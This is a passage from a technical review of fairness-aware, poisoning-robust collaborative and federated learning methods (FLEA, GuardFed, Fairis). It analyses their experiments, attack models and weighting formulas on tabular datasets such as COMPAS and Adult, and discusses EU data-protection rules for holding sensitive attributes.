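Most experiments in the final version of *FLEA* (2022) use linear models on tables of personal records. Iofinova and colleagues randomly split each of four datasets into five sources and manipulated two of the sources. They tried ten manipulations, such as swapping people's recorded sex, flipping outcomes, or replacing records with genuine ones from elsewhere so that sex predicted the outcome perfectly. They also ran a case with no manipulation.

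The table gives each method's lowest accuracy and largest demographic parity gap between the sexes across all eleven cases. The two values may come from different cases. All methods use the same fairness-aware training. "Majority vote" trains one model per source and takes the majority vote of their predictions, and "clean only" is an ideal learner told in advance which sources to ignore.

| Dataset | All data merged | Majority vote | FLEA | Clean only |
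|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 66.2%, 0.224 | 69.9%, 0.091 | 70.2%, 0.021 | 70.3%, 0.018 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.1%, 0.211 | 64.9%, 0.129 | 65.9%, 0.055 | 66.2%, 0.038 |
| Drugs (cocaine use) | 60.0%, 0.277 | 61.0%, 0.332 | 64.3%, 0.074 | 64.4%, 0.064 |
| German Credit | 58.0%, 0.213 | 61.9%, 0.377 | 65.9%, 0.066 | 67.3%, 0.056 |

FLEA came close to the ideal learner on both measures. Fairness-aware training on the merged data left gaps above 0.2, so a fairness method alone gave little protection. The earlier filter by Konstantinov and colleagues, which uses only discrepancy, raised accuracy on Adult to 69.3% and changed nothing on the other three datasets. This filter removes a source only when its discrepancy from the others exceeds a threshold taken from the theory. On small datasets, that threshold is close to or above 1, the maximum possible discrepancy.

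A model that gave everyone the more common answer would be more accurate on Adult than any in the table, and it would have no gap, as in Kasyap and colleagues' experiments. The same is true on German Credit, where 70% of people have the positive outcome. FLEA did not cause this weakness. Its filtering restores the result of clean training, but clean training does not produce a useful model in these two rows.

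Iofinova and colleagues also used 2018 census data with one source per US state, 51 in all. With 20 sources manipulated, merging all the sources gave a gap of 0.266, while FLEA's gap was 0.006. With 25 manipulated, close to the theoretical limit, FLEA's gap rose to 0.058 and its accuracy fell to 74.0%, about a percentage point below the ideal.

They then removed one distance at a time. Without discrepancy, accuracy on Drugs fell from 64.4% to 52.1%. Without disparity, the gap grew from 0.070 to 0.111 on Drugs, and from 0.005 to 0.044 on the census data with 20 manipulated sources. Removing disbalance made no noticeable difference, so disbalance is needed mainly for the proof. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that disparity did more harm than good with 25 manipulated states, because it is hard to estimate from small samples. In their results, however, removing it improved only accuracy, which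 rose by one point, while the worst gap grew from 0.058 to 0.101.

FLEA protects more complex models less well. Filtering with linear models and then training decision trees saves computation, but the theorem doesn't cover this combination. On German Credit, the combination left a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.072 for the ideal learner. The guarantee also applies only to demographic parity. Equal opportunity or equalized odds would need a different disparity measure, which Iofinova and colleagues consider feasible.

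None of the ten manipulations came from an adaptive attacker, who would design false data to stay just below the cut-off. The theorem covers such attackers, but only when sources have far more data than these did. With 160 training records per source, as in German Credit, honest sources differ a good deal by chance, so an attacker could falsify some data without standing out.

*Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) presents a method that uses trusted data to cope even when most clients are unreliable, which FLEA cannot do. The paper does not compare the method with FLEA, so it is unclear which works better when most clients are honest.

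### Honest sources that serve a minority

The honest sources in the census experiment differed in many ways, but about half of the people in every state are women. The experiment therefore did not test the case that matters most for rare groups, where one source provides most of the data about a group.

Suppose five clinics have 1,000 patients each, and none of the clinics is malicious. An ethnic minority makes up 2% of patients at four clinics and 60% at the fifth. The disbalance between the fifth clinic and each of the others is 0.58. If the other four resemble one another, FLEA rejects the fifth clinic, along with one of the four. This reduces the number of minority patients in the data from 680 to 60.

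The theorem does not apply here. The minority is 13.6% of all patients, so $\eta$ would have to be below 0.008, but a disbalance of 0.58 implies that $\eta$ is at least 0.29. A larger $\beta$ would not help unless it kept every source. Like Krum, FLEA treats distance from the majority as evidence of manipulation, although it measures that distance on data, not model parameters. Removing disbalance from the score might keep the clinic from being filtered out if its patients are otherwise similar, but then a malicious source could change the groups' shares unnoticed.

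### What a federated version would need

Trivedi and colleagues note that most research covers only one or two of group fairness, robustness and federated learning. FLEA covers group fairness and robustness. It needs every source's records, including sensitive attributes, on one machine, and Iofinova and colleagues describe their setting as centralised, with no privacy constraints. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *AFed* that methods that need central access to sensitive information are impractical for federated learning. A federated version of FLEA would have to estimate the three distances for every pair of clients without seeing their data.

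Disbalance is the easiest to measure, because each client only has to report its groups' shares. *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides an estimator for discrepancy. Two clients jointly train a small network to guess which of them a record came from, using federated averaging so that the records never leave the clients. If the network's balanced accuracy is $b$, the estimated distance is $2b - 1$, which is 0 for random guessing ($b$ = 50%) and 1 for perfect guessing.

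This estimate may be larger than FLEA's discrepancy. The network can use any difference between the clients' records, including differences that don't affect any model's error, so an honest client with unusual patients might look even more distant.

Bao and colleagues use the distances to group similar clients into coalitions that each train their own model. With 20 clients that held different mixes of clothing images, this reached 92.5% accuracy. Two methods that grouped clients by their model parameters reached only 57% and 69%, which suggests that comparing parameters is a poor substitute for comparing data. Grouping clients by the direction of their updates reached 92.1%. *Novel clustered federated learning based on local loss* (2024) also groups clients by a discrepancy between their data. Neither paper's method measures differences in group fairness or defends against attackers.

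Disparity could probably be estimated in a similar way. FLEA already turns it into a training task, so two clients could train the classifier together, one teaching it to predict each person's group and the other teaching it to predict the opposite group. Each client would then report the classifier's approval rate for both groups. The number of pairs would be a problem in large networks. FLEA trains 2,550 classifiers for 51 clients, but it would need about a million for 1,000 phones, and each classifier would take several rounds of communication. Iofinova and colleagues expect random sampling could reduce this number.

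Privacy is a further constraint, because even a distance reveals something about a client's data. *Federated and differentially private estimation of KL divergence* (2024) describes private ways to estimate one common distance, and notes that research on private distance estimation in this setting has been limited. Iofinova and colleagues had rejected KL divergence for FLEA because estimating it takes too much data.

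Dishonest clients are the hardest problem for a federated version of FLEA. In FLEA, a malicious source hands over one dataset, and the learner uses the same data for every comparison and for training. In a federated version, the client would help measure its own distance from the others. It could appear identical to all of them by using different data with each partner, or by reporting whatever accuracy makes the balanced accuracy 50%. Cryptographic proofs might force it to use the same data throughout. They would not have to show that the data are genuine, since FLEA tolerates false data that are close enough to the honest data.

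Those proofs would also have to cover training, since a malicious client can send updates unrelated to its data. Without such proofs, a server that filters clients by their data would still have to check their updates in every round.

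## GuardFed: scoring every client on both accuracy and fairness

A federated server can test each client's model on records of its own, though it cannot inspect clients' records as FLEA does. Yanli Li and colleagues base their defence in *GuardFed* on such tests. In every round, the server measures how closely each client's update agrees with a trusted model and how unequally the client's model treats two demographic groups. It combines the two measurements into a trust score and averages only the updates that score high enough.

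The server takes these measurements itself because malicious clients could report false ones. It cannot tell from parameters alone whether an unusual client is honest, so GuardFed needs reference data that include people's sensitive attributes. European Union law restricts who may hold such data.

### The dual-facet attack

Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker would target both accuracy and fairness, as their dual-facet attack does. In the synchronous version, every malicious client attacks both. In the split version, some attack accuracy and the others attack fairness.

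A client attacks fairness by swapping the sensitive attribute in all its records, for example listing every man as a woman and vice versa, and training on the result. In the experiments, clients attack accuracy with an earlier method called Fall of Empires, in which they estimate the average honest update and send a scaled copy pointing the opposite way.

Swapping the attribute works only if the model takes it as an input. Every method in the experiments uses reweighting, which weights each record according to the person's group and outcome. Swapping the attribute in all of a client's records exchanges the group labels but leaves each person's weight the same, so a model without the attribute as an input would learn exactly what it learns from unaltered records.

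Earlier defences each protect either fairness or accuracy. FairGuard, by Sheng, Yang and Bao, defends against attribute swapping. Its server runs each client's model on randomly generated records and clusters the clients by the results to find the malicious ones. FLTrust defends against accuracy attacks by comparing each client's update with the server's own update. Li and colleagues also test a hybrid in which FairGuard selects the clients and FLTrust weights their updates.

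### How the server scores a client

The server starts with real records equal to 1% of the training data and generates synthetic records equal to another 4%. The generator, a Gaussian copula, learns the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns, then draws new rows that match both. It cannot add information that the real records lack. It also captures only relationships between pairs of columns, so it would miss, for example, that past arrests predict reoffending well in one group and badly in another.

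The server then trains a reference model on these data. Each record with group $a$ and outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

Suppose the data contain 500 men and 500 women, and 300 of the men but 100 of the women have high incomes. A high-income woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2, and a high-income man gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67. Each group's high earners then count as 200 people, so sex no longer predicts income in the weighted data.

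When a client's model arrives, the server computes two numbers. The deviation index is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the change that would turn the global model into the reference model, or zero if the cosine is negative. The fairness index is the equal opportunity gap of the client's model on the reference data. Both names are misleading, because a high deviation index means close agreement and a high fairness index means an unfair model. The trust score is

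$$\text{Trust} = \text{Dev} \cdot e^{-\tau \cdot \text{Fair}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how heavily the server penalises unfairness. With a deviation index of 0.8 and $\tau = 5$, a client whose gap is 0.05 scores $0.8 \times e^{-0.25} = 0.62$. A client with the same deviation index and a gap of 0.40 scores $0.8 \times e^{-2} = 0.11$. If the threshold were 0.3, the server would accept the client with the smaller gap and reject the other. All accepted updates count equally in the average, whatever their scores and however much data the clients have.

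Li and colleagues chose an exponential so that small differences in fairness between clients would matter little and large ones a lot.

### Results on COMPAS

COMPAS is a dataset of US criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. The sensitive attribute is race, which separates African-American defendants from everyone else. Li and colleagues divided the records among 100 clients and selected 20 of them in each round, 20% of them malicious. The table shows the results on heterogeneous data, first without an attack and then under the split attack. Class-Balanced FL is an earlier method, by some of the same researchers, that tests clients' models on server data.

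| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.5 → 54.6 | 0.152 → 0.034 |
| FairFed | 66.3 → 53.5 | 0.066 → 0.076 |
| FairGuard | 65.5 → 54.3 | 0.144 → 0.040 |
| Median | 65.7 → 65.3 | 0.194 → 0.258 |
| FLTrust | 64.6 → 63.2 | 0.200 → 0.217 |
| Class-Balanced FL | 63.4 → 62.1 | 0.210 → 0.211 |
| FLTrust–FairGuard hybrid | 64.2 → 63.7 | 0.167 → 0.239 |
| GuardFed | 66.1 → 65.8 | 0.047 → 0.055 |

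Under attack, only GuardFed combined high accuracy with a small fairness gap. The median kept its accuracy at 65.3% but had a gap of 0.258, and the hybrid did little better.

Much of the median's gap existed before the attack. With only honest clients, FedAvg had a gap of 0.152, and switching to the median raised it to 0.194. The attack added another 0.064. The increase without an attack fits Rance and Svoboda's finding that robust training methods can themselves make a model unfair.

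Attribute swapping probably did not cause that increase. With Fall of Empires alone, the median's gap was 0.262, slightly more than under the split attack. With swapping alone, it was 0.139, less than without any attack. The hybrid's gap followed the same pattern, at 0.280 under the accuracy attack alone and 0.154 under swapping alone. An accuracy attack can therefore widen the gap even when a robust rule seems to have stopped the attack, and adding a fairness attack widened neither gap here.

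Swapping alone raised the gap from 0.152 to 0.409 under FedAvg, while accuracy fell by less than one point. FairGuard kept the gap at 0.116 under the same attack, so it works against the threat it was designed for.

### A broken model that looks fair

When clients had similar data, both versions of the dual-facet attack reduced FairFed, which adjusts clients' weights for fairness, to exactly 50% accuracy. Its equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps were both 0.000, as they were for the loan model that rejects everyone, so it would be the best model in the study if judged by fairness alone.

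Li and colleagues point this out and disregard the fairness figures of any model whose accuracy is below 60% on COMPAS or 80% on Adult. Such a rule is necessary, but here it excludes the clearest case of an attack that harms both goals. On heterogeneous COMPAS data, the synchronous attack lowered FairFed's accuracy from 66.3% to 59.8% and raised its gap from 0.066 to 0.341, but the rule discards that gap because 59.8% is just below the limit. For most other methods on COMPAS, either accuracy collapsed and the gap became meaningless, or accuracy held up and the gap widened.

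### Results on Adult

GuardFed's advantage is less clear on the Adult income dataset, where sex is the sensitive attribute. The table again shows results without an attack and under the split attack.

| Method | Similar data: accuracy (%) | Similar data: gap | Heterogeneous data: accuracy (%) | Heterogeneous data: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.1 → 78.4 | 0.018 → 0.018 | 82.2 → 78.3 | 0.055 → 0.025 |
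| Median | 82.6 → 83.4 | 0.028 → 0.020 | 81.5 → 82.1 | 0.065 → 0.018 |
| Hybrid | 82.7 → 82.0 | 0.313 → 0.265 | 82.0 → 81.9 | 0.267 → 0.250 |
| GuardFed | 83.7 → 83.7 | 0.022 → 0.051 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 0.033 → 0.015 |

Under the split attack, the median was about as accurate as GuardFed. Its equal opportunity gap was smaller than GuardFed's on similar data and almost the same on heterogeneous data. The median therefore defended effectively against the dual-facet attack in both tests, although Li and colleagues conclude that no existing method can. GuardFed did better on heterogeneous data under the other attacks. With swapping alone, for instance, its gap was 0.011, compared with 0.133 for the median.

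The hybrid was already very unfair without an attack, and the attack made its gap slightly smaller, so its failure on Adult is due to the defence itself.

GuardFed also did little to reduce the demographic parity gap on Adult. Under the split attack, the gap was 0.090 on similar data and 0.084 on heterogeneous data, compared with 0.109 and 0.088 for the median. This is unsurprising because the fairness index measures only equal opportunity.

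### Whether accuracy and fairness still conflict

Li and colleagues write that GuardFed "does not compromise between learning performance and fairness". Some of their results support this. On heterogeneous COMPAS data without an attack, GuardFed was slightly more accurate than FedAvg, and its fairness gap was less than a third as large. Ordinary training often stops short of the Pareto front, so a defence can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness.

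But in their own test of $\tau$ on heterogeneous Adult data, raising it from 0.1 to 50 narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy. Under the split attack, the model broke down completely at 50, probably because the server rejects almost every client at that setting. By the formula, a client with a deviation index of 0.8 and a gap of only 0.05 would score 0.07. Li and colleagues call this a trade-off and advise choosing $\tau$ according to which goal matters more. They consider the losses marginal over most of the range, which is a narrower claim than saying there is no compromise.

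At $\tau = 0.1$, the low end of the range, even the most unfair client loses less than 10% of its score, so the fairness index has almost no effect. If GuardFed outperforms other methods across a wide range of $\tau$, as Li and colleagues report, then agreement with the reweighted reference model may account for most of its advantage. FLTrust uses a similar comparison, yet its gap on COMPAS under the split attack was 0.217, four times GuardFed's. The reweighted reference model or the threshold could explain the difference, but the researchers did not test GuardFed's parts separately.

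They also report only the difference between the groups' rates, not the rates themselves, so the smaller gap could partly reflect levelling down.

The amount of reference data matters more than they suggest. They varied it from 1% of the dataset, all of it real, to 10%. Under the split attack on Adult, the gap fell from about 0.07 with 4% to about 0.01 with 10%, a sevenfold drop, though they describe the gains beyond 4% as marginal. Their main results give a gap of 0.015 for the same attack with 5%, so most of the improvement would have come from one additional percentage point of data. Random variation between runs could also explain the drop, but they report no repeated runs.

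GuardFed also worked when Li and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 50%, more than the median or the trimmed mean can tolerate. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5 points on both datasets. The fairness gap peaked at about 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.08 on Adult. The researchers say these gaps are smaller than those of existing methods without an attack, but FairFed's gap on Adult without an attack was 0.056, which is smaller than GuardFed's peak.

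### Results that the method does not explain

On COMPAS with similar data, GuardFed's fairness gap was 0.044 without an attack but 0.004 when malicious clients swapped attributes. The gap was also smaller under swapping in the other three settings. A perfect filter would remove the malicious clients and leave a gap close to the one without an attack. Li and colleagues cite the small gaps as evidence of GuardFed's strength but do not explain why the attack improved fairness.

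Chance could account for the difference on COMPAS. The dataset has roughly 7,000 records, and if a fifth of them were used for testing, the test set would include about 300 people from each group who reoffended. The measured gap would then have a standard error of about 0.04, making 0.004 hard to distinguish from 0.044, though 0.055 would still be clearly smaller than 0.258.

Alternatively, GuardFed may have accepted some malicious clients that offset an existing bias. The gap is an absolute value, so it does not show which group the model favours. If GuardFed's model slightly favoured one group, an attack that pushed it towards the other could bring the gap close to zero.

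Some results are also identical under different attacks. For example, FLTrust's results on similar COMPAS data match on all three measures under swapping alone and under the synchronous attack. A defence that rejects the same clients in two experiments could produce the same model, so such matches are not necessarily errors.

Other matching fairness gaps cannot come from identical models, because the accuracies differ. On heterogeneous COMPAS data, GuardFed has an equal opportunity gap of 0.055 and a demographic parity gap of 0.071 under both Fall of Empires and the split attack. On heterogeneous Adult data, these gaps are 0.015 and 0.084 under both attacks, but accuracy differs by a full percentage point. When clients have similar Adult data, FLTrust and the hybrid have the same demographic parity gap in all five conditions but different accuracies.

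Two different models can have the same gap by coincidence, but this is unlikely to happen so often. Copying errors seem more likely, and they may affect GuardFed's main result, since 0.055 is one of the repeated values.

Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about the fairness measure "AEOD", which they define as the equal opportunity gap but later call the equalized odds difference. If a positive prediction means reoffending, the equal opportunity gap leaves out people wrongly predicted to reoffend, the error at the centre of the public controversy over COMPAS.

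### Adaptive attackers and rejected honest clients

None of the attacks were adapted to GuardFed. Fall of Empires reverses the average honest update, so its deviation index is probably zero whenever honest clients agree with the reference model. Attribute swapping changes the data in a fixed way, regardless of the server's test. By contrast, FLTrust includes an attack designed specifically against its own defence.

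An attacker who knew the trust score could stay just above the threshold. With $\tau = 5$, a threshold of 0.3 and a deviation index of 0.8, the server accepts any client whose gap is below

$$\frac{\ln(0.8/0.3)}{5} = 0.196$$

A client just under this limit counts as much as a perfectly fair one. The limit is higher for clients that agree more closely with the reference model, so an attacker could use good accuracy to make up for unfairness. Li and colleagues do not report the threshold they used, so readers cannot calculate the limit in their experiments.

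The attack that Kasyap and colleagues designed would be a harder test than swapping, because their malicious client could measure the gap on its own data and stop at the limit. Its data would only approximate the server's, but the approximation would be good if both came from the same population.

Unlike FLTrust, GuardFed does not rescale updates to the same length, so an accepted client can gain influence by sending a longer update. The fairness test would prevent this only if that update made the client's own model too unfair.

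Li and colleagues also do not count how many honest clients GuardFed rejects. It could wrongly reject many of them and the model could still have high overall accuracy. In Rance and Svoboda's XOR example, a fairness filter permanently excluded the only client from which the model could have learned to be fair.

The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. To make clients' data differ, Li and colleagues divided the records using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 5, a setting they call highly heterogeneous. If they applied it to two equally common outcomes, about two-thirds of clients would have between 35% and 65% positive cases, and few would be very unusual. Neither dataset has a small minority group either, since African-American defendants make up about half of COMPAS and women about a third of Adult.

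The reference data might also represent a small minority poorly. One percent of COMPAS is at most about 70 people, so a random sample could easily miss the group, as with FLTrust's small reference set. Synthetic records would not help, because the generator learns about the group only from the real records.

The fairness index would be imprecise even if the groups were equal in size. If the synthetic records were as informative as real ones, a client's measured gap on COMPAS would have a standard error of about 0.08. With $\tau = 5$, an error of that size would lower a perfectly fair client's score by a third. The server tests all clients on the same records, so the error affects them similarly, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for it.

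### Whether a server may hold sensitive attributes

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a server's operator to hold sensitive attributes to test for bias, but it sets strict conditions for "special categories" of personal data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains that these include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but generally not gender or age. GuardFed's test on Adult would therefore need only an ordinary legal basis, while its test on COMPAS would need an exception to the restrictions on special categories.

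Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024) explains that this permission accompanied a new obligation for those providers to examine their datasets for bias. *It's complicated* (2025) describes the provision as a response to the tension between data protection and removing bias, since computing a fairness measure can require data that the GDPR protects.

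The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Both the company that builds a shared model and a hospital that uses it could therefore rely on the exception. The exception already applies, although the main obligations for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

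The processing must still be "strictly necessary", a requirement that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The operator must also secure the data, restrict access, record why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. GuardFed uses its reference data in every round, so the operator would probably have to keep them until training finished and could not save them for unrelated projects. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and would break both laws if it later used them for marketing.

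The exception also requires that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* considers this reasonable because anonymisation helps protect individuals from being targeted. Four-fifths of GuardFed's reference data are synthetic, but the generator has to learn from real records, so the operator cannot avoid processing some. A regulator might ask why the operator does not use a method such as EquFL, which builds its synthetic dataset from early global models. The operator could reply that Yu and colleagues tested EquFL only with honest clients, and that malicious ones could corrupt those early models.

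The law may change again. In October 2026, member states agreed on their position on a separate reform that would amend the GDPR, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org (under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*).

The most awkward condition for federated learning is that special categories of data must not be transmitted to other parties or accessed by them. On a plain reading, hospitals could not rely on Article 4a to each send a separate server operator a few records that include patients' ethnicity, even though such a sample would best represent their patients. The operator would need to use records that it already holds or collects itself, and these may leave out a minority group whose members attend only one of the hospitals.

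## Fairis: giving biased clients less weight instead of removing them

Trivedi and colleagues propose Fairis, which gives clients with larger equal opportunity gaps less weight in the average instead of rejecting them. Each client measures its own gap and reports it to the server. GuardFed's server, in contrast, either accepts or rejects each client's update, and it needs records with people's sensitive attributes to decide. Fairis needs no such records, but its weakness is that the server has to trust the clients' reports.

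Fairis is a response to FairFed, which also adjusts clients' weights for fairness, but by comparing each client with the whole network.

### How FairFed sets its weights

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, start from FedAvg's weights. In every round, each client tests the global model on its own data and obtains a local gap $F_k$. The clients also contribute, through secure aggregation, to a calculation of the gap in everyone's data combined, $F_{\text{global}}$. Each client's weight $\bar\omega_k$ then changes according to the distance between the two:

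$$\bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta), \qquad \Delta_k = |F_{\text{global}} - F_k|$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance and $\beta$ sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1. A client with data on only one group has no gap to measure, so FairFed instead uses the distance between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy.

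The rule gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global gap, even when both gaps are large. FairFed therefore relies on clients to reduce bias in their own training. In one test on Adult, FairFed was fairer than FedAvg with the same local training only when at least 40% of clients did this.

With enough such clients, FairFed works well when clients' data differ. When Ezzeldin and colleagues split Adult very unevenly by sex among five clients, FedAvg had an equal opportunity gap of 0.174. Reweighting the records at each client cut the gap to 0.065, and adding FairFed cut it to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. In a small study of stress among nursing staff, the gap fell from 0.199 to 0.004 and accuracy from 56.7% to 55.6%. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings that gave each method its smallest gap. When clients' data were similar, adding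 FairFed to reweighting made almost no difference, which fits Kasyap and colleagues' finding that FairFed did no better than FedAvg against their attack.

### Matching the global score

If a rule gives more weight to typical clients, an attacker can gain weight by being exactly as unfair as the average. Suppose three clients have equally large datasets, and the two honest ones have gaps of 0.10 and 0.85. The attacker trains a model with a gap of 0.475, the honest average, so the average of all three is also 0.475. The attacker's distance from that average is zero, each honest client's is 0.375, and the average distance is 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the attacker's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.583 in one round, and each honest client's falls to 0.208.

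An attacker that does not know the honest average can copy the global score from the previous round. Its error then shrinks each round by a factor equal to its share of the data. When Trivedi and colleagues calculated this for the same two honest clients, the attacker's weight rose to 0.55, 0.79, 0.98 and 1.00 over four rounds, which gave it control of the whole model.

The attack also limits its own damage, because an attacker can keep a zero distance only while its gap equals the honest average. If the honest clients are perfectly fair, the attacker has to become fair too. On the German Credit dataset, the honest clients reported gaps of zero. The attacker matched them and ended with a weight of 0.349, slightly above an equal share, but its model's gap on test data was only 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as unfair as possible. On two other datasets, the honest clients were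 unfair, so the attacker could keep more of its bias, but it failed to match the global score within 16 rounds. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the weakness is real but that this attack does little damage under any rule.

Their version of FairFed scores each client's newly trained model and averages the scores, whereas the original, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, scores the shared global model on each client's data. In the original, an attacker cannot set its score just by training differently. It would have to choose suitable data or lie. Lying would be easy because each client computes its own weight before secure aggregation hides it.

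### Weighting by the absolute gap

Fairis ignores the global score. If $F_k$ is the equal opportunity gap of client $k$'s own model on its own data, the client's weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

For example, suppose one client has a gap of 0.85 and two others have gaps of 0.22. With $\eta = 1.01$, their scores before normalisation are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.79. The biased client therefore gets 0.16/1.74, or 9%, of the weight, and the others get 45% each. With $\eta = 1.32$, the scores are 0.47, 1.10 and 1.10, and the biased client gets 18% of the weight.

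A larger $\eta$ makes the weights more equal. Rewriting the formula for $K$ clients with an average gap $\bar F$ shows why:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar F - F_k}{K\eta - \sum_j F_j}$$

Each client gets an equal share plus or minus a correction that shrinks as $\eta$ grows. Trivedi and colleagues recommend keeping $\eta$ at or below $(K+1)/K$, which is 1.33 for three clients and 1.1 for ten.

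Fairis does not account for how much data each client has, so a clinic with 1,000 records can count as much as a hospital with 9,000. A variant called Fairis-N multiplies each client's score by its number of records. When all clients report the same gap, Fairis weights them equally, while Fairis-N gives them the same weights as FedAvg.

### Three guarantees about weight

Trivedi and colleagues proved three properties of both versions and checked the proofs by computer. If the other clients' reports stay the same, a client that becomes more biased always loses weight. No client's weight reaches zero. A biased client can never get the weight it would have if it were perfectly fair.

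To prove these properties, let $S$ be the sum of the other clients' scores $\eta - F_j$. Then $\omega_k = 1 - S/(S + \eta - F_k)$, which falls as $F_k$ rises. The weight stays above zero because $\eta$ is larger than any possible gap. It is highest at $F_k = 0$, so the last property follows from the first. The same argument covers colluding attackers, because their combined weight falls whenever any of them becomes more biased.

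The last property is weaker than it sounds. In the example above, a client with no gap would get 39.0% of the weight, and one with a gap of 0.05 would get 37.8%.

A client that loses weight also does not necessarily do less harm. Trivedi and colleagues describe an attacker that tries to maximise the product of its weight and its gap. When $\eta = 1.01$ and two honest clients each have a gap of 0.22, the attacker's best choice is a gap of about 0.57, which leaves it 22% of the weight and gives a product of 0.12. A gap of 0.85 gives only 0.08, so a clever attacker would be moderately rather than extremely biased. Fairis does reduce the maximum product, since an attacker with an equal share of the weight and a gap of 1 would reach 0.33.

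A low weight alone does not limit a client's influence, because an attacker with 9% of the weight can send an update eleven times as long. Gao and colleagues showed that a single attacker using enlarged updates could defeat both FairFed and a rule based on absolute gaps. The Fairis server therefore clips updates, scaling down any that are longer than a limit $C$. A client can then move the global model by at most $\omega_k C$, which shrinks as the client's reported gap grows.

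To choose $C$, Trivedi and colleagues ran the training without an attacker and set it to the length that 90% of honest updates stayed under. A real server could not be sure that its trial run was free of attackers. In the experiments, clipping shortened between 9% and 31% of honest updates, depending on the rule and dataset. It may affect honest clients with unusual data most, if their updates tend to be longer. Clipping limits only the length of an update, whereas Chang and Shokri greatly changed the demographic parity gap through just 104 parameters.

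### Attackers that stay accurate

Fairis should be tested against attackers that keep most of their accuracy, because those that lose a lot are easy to catch by other means. Trivedi and colleagues ran this test with three clients, one of them malicious, on the German Credit, Adult and Taiwan Credit datasets. Taiwan Credit covers 30,000 credit card customers and is used to predict default. The attacker used a training method similar to the one in Kasyap and colleagues' attack. The clients shared only the first two layers of a four-layer network.

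Each cell in the table gives the attacker's weight under Fairis with $\eta = 1.01$. Equal weighting would give the attacker 0.333. The number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, between the attacker's accuracy and its accuracy in a run without an attack.

| Dataset | Weakest attack | Weak | Strong | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.324 (4.0) | 0.224 (6.3) | 0.118 (7.0) | 0.005 (14.5) |
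| Taiwan Credit | 0.268 (1.2) | 0.198 (0.5) | 0.152 (3.8) | 0.048 (11.1) |
| Adult | 0.343 (5.7) | 0.335 (18.3) | 0.336 (23.8) | 0.183 (20.1) |

The best evidence for Fairis comes from the Taiwan Credit dataset. The weak attack lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by about half a percentage point, too little for an accuracy check to detect, but gave the model a fairness gap of 0.550. Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41%, from 0.333 to 0.198.

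An equal share is a fair baseline for judging the fairness scores, because Fairis and equal weighting both ignore the size of clients' datasets. But most networks use FedAvg, which weights clients by dataset size, and the attacker held only 21% of the Taiwan data. Switching from FedAvg to Fairis would therefore reduce the attacker's weight only from 0.210 to 0.198. Under the weakest attack, the switch would increase it to 0.268.

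On Adult, Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight in three of the four tests, because the honest clients' own models were so unfair that the attacker's fairness gap was below average. None of the attacks on Adult stayed within the five-point limit that Trivedi and colleagues set for a stealthy attack, so an accuracy check might have caught them. A stealthier attacker could still benefit, since the problem depends only on how unfair the honest clients' models are.

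### Less weight without a fairer model

Reducing the attacker's weight is useful only if it makes the honest clients' models fairer. The next table shows results under the strongest attack. Each cell gives the attacker's weight, followed by the honest clients' average equal opportunity gap.

| Method | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.395, 0.378 | 0.210, 0.485 | 0.303, 0.519 |
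| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.420 | 0.333, 0.542 | 0.333, 0.479 |
| FairFed ($\beta = 1$) | 0.380, 0.356 | 0.000, 0.466 | 0.180, 0.499 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$) | 0.005, 0.386 | 0.048, 0.409 | 0.183, 0.510 |
| Fairis-N ($\eta = 1.01$) | 0.007, 0.384 | 0.007, 0.382 | 0.185, 0.525 |

Fairis clearly helped only on Taiwan Credit, where the gap fell from 0.485 under FedAvg to 0.409 under Fairis and 0.382 under Fairis-N. On German Credit, Fairis reduced the attacker's weight to almost zero, yet the honest clients' gap was slightly larger than under FedAvg. The paper's text reports the opposite result (0.364 for Fairis and 0.390 for FedAvg), but these figures do not match its table. On Adult, equal weights did best. The results are averages of only three runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

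Trivedi and colleagues state that their proofs bound the attacker's influence but do not guarantee a fairer model. Bias in the honest clients' data remains no matter how much weight the attacker has.

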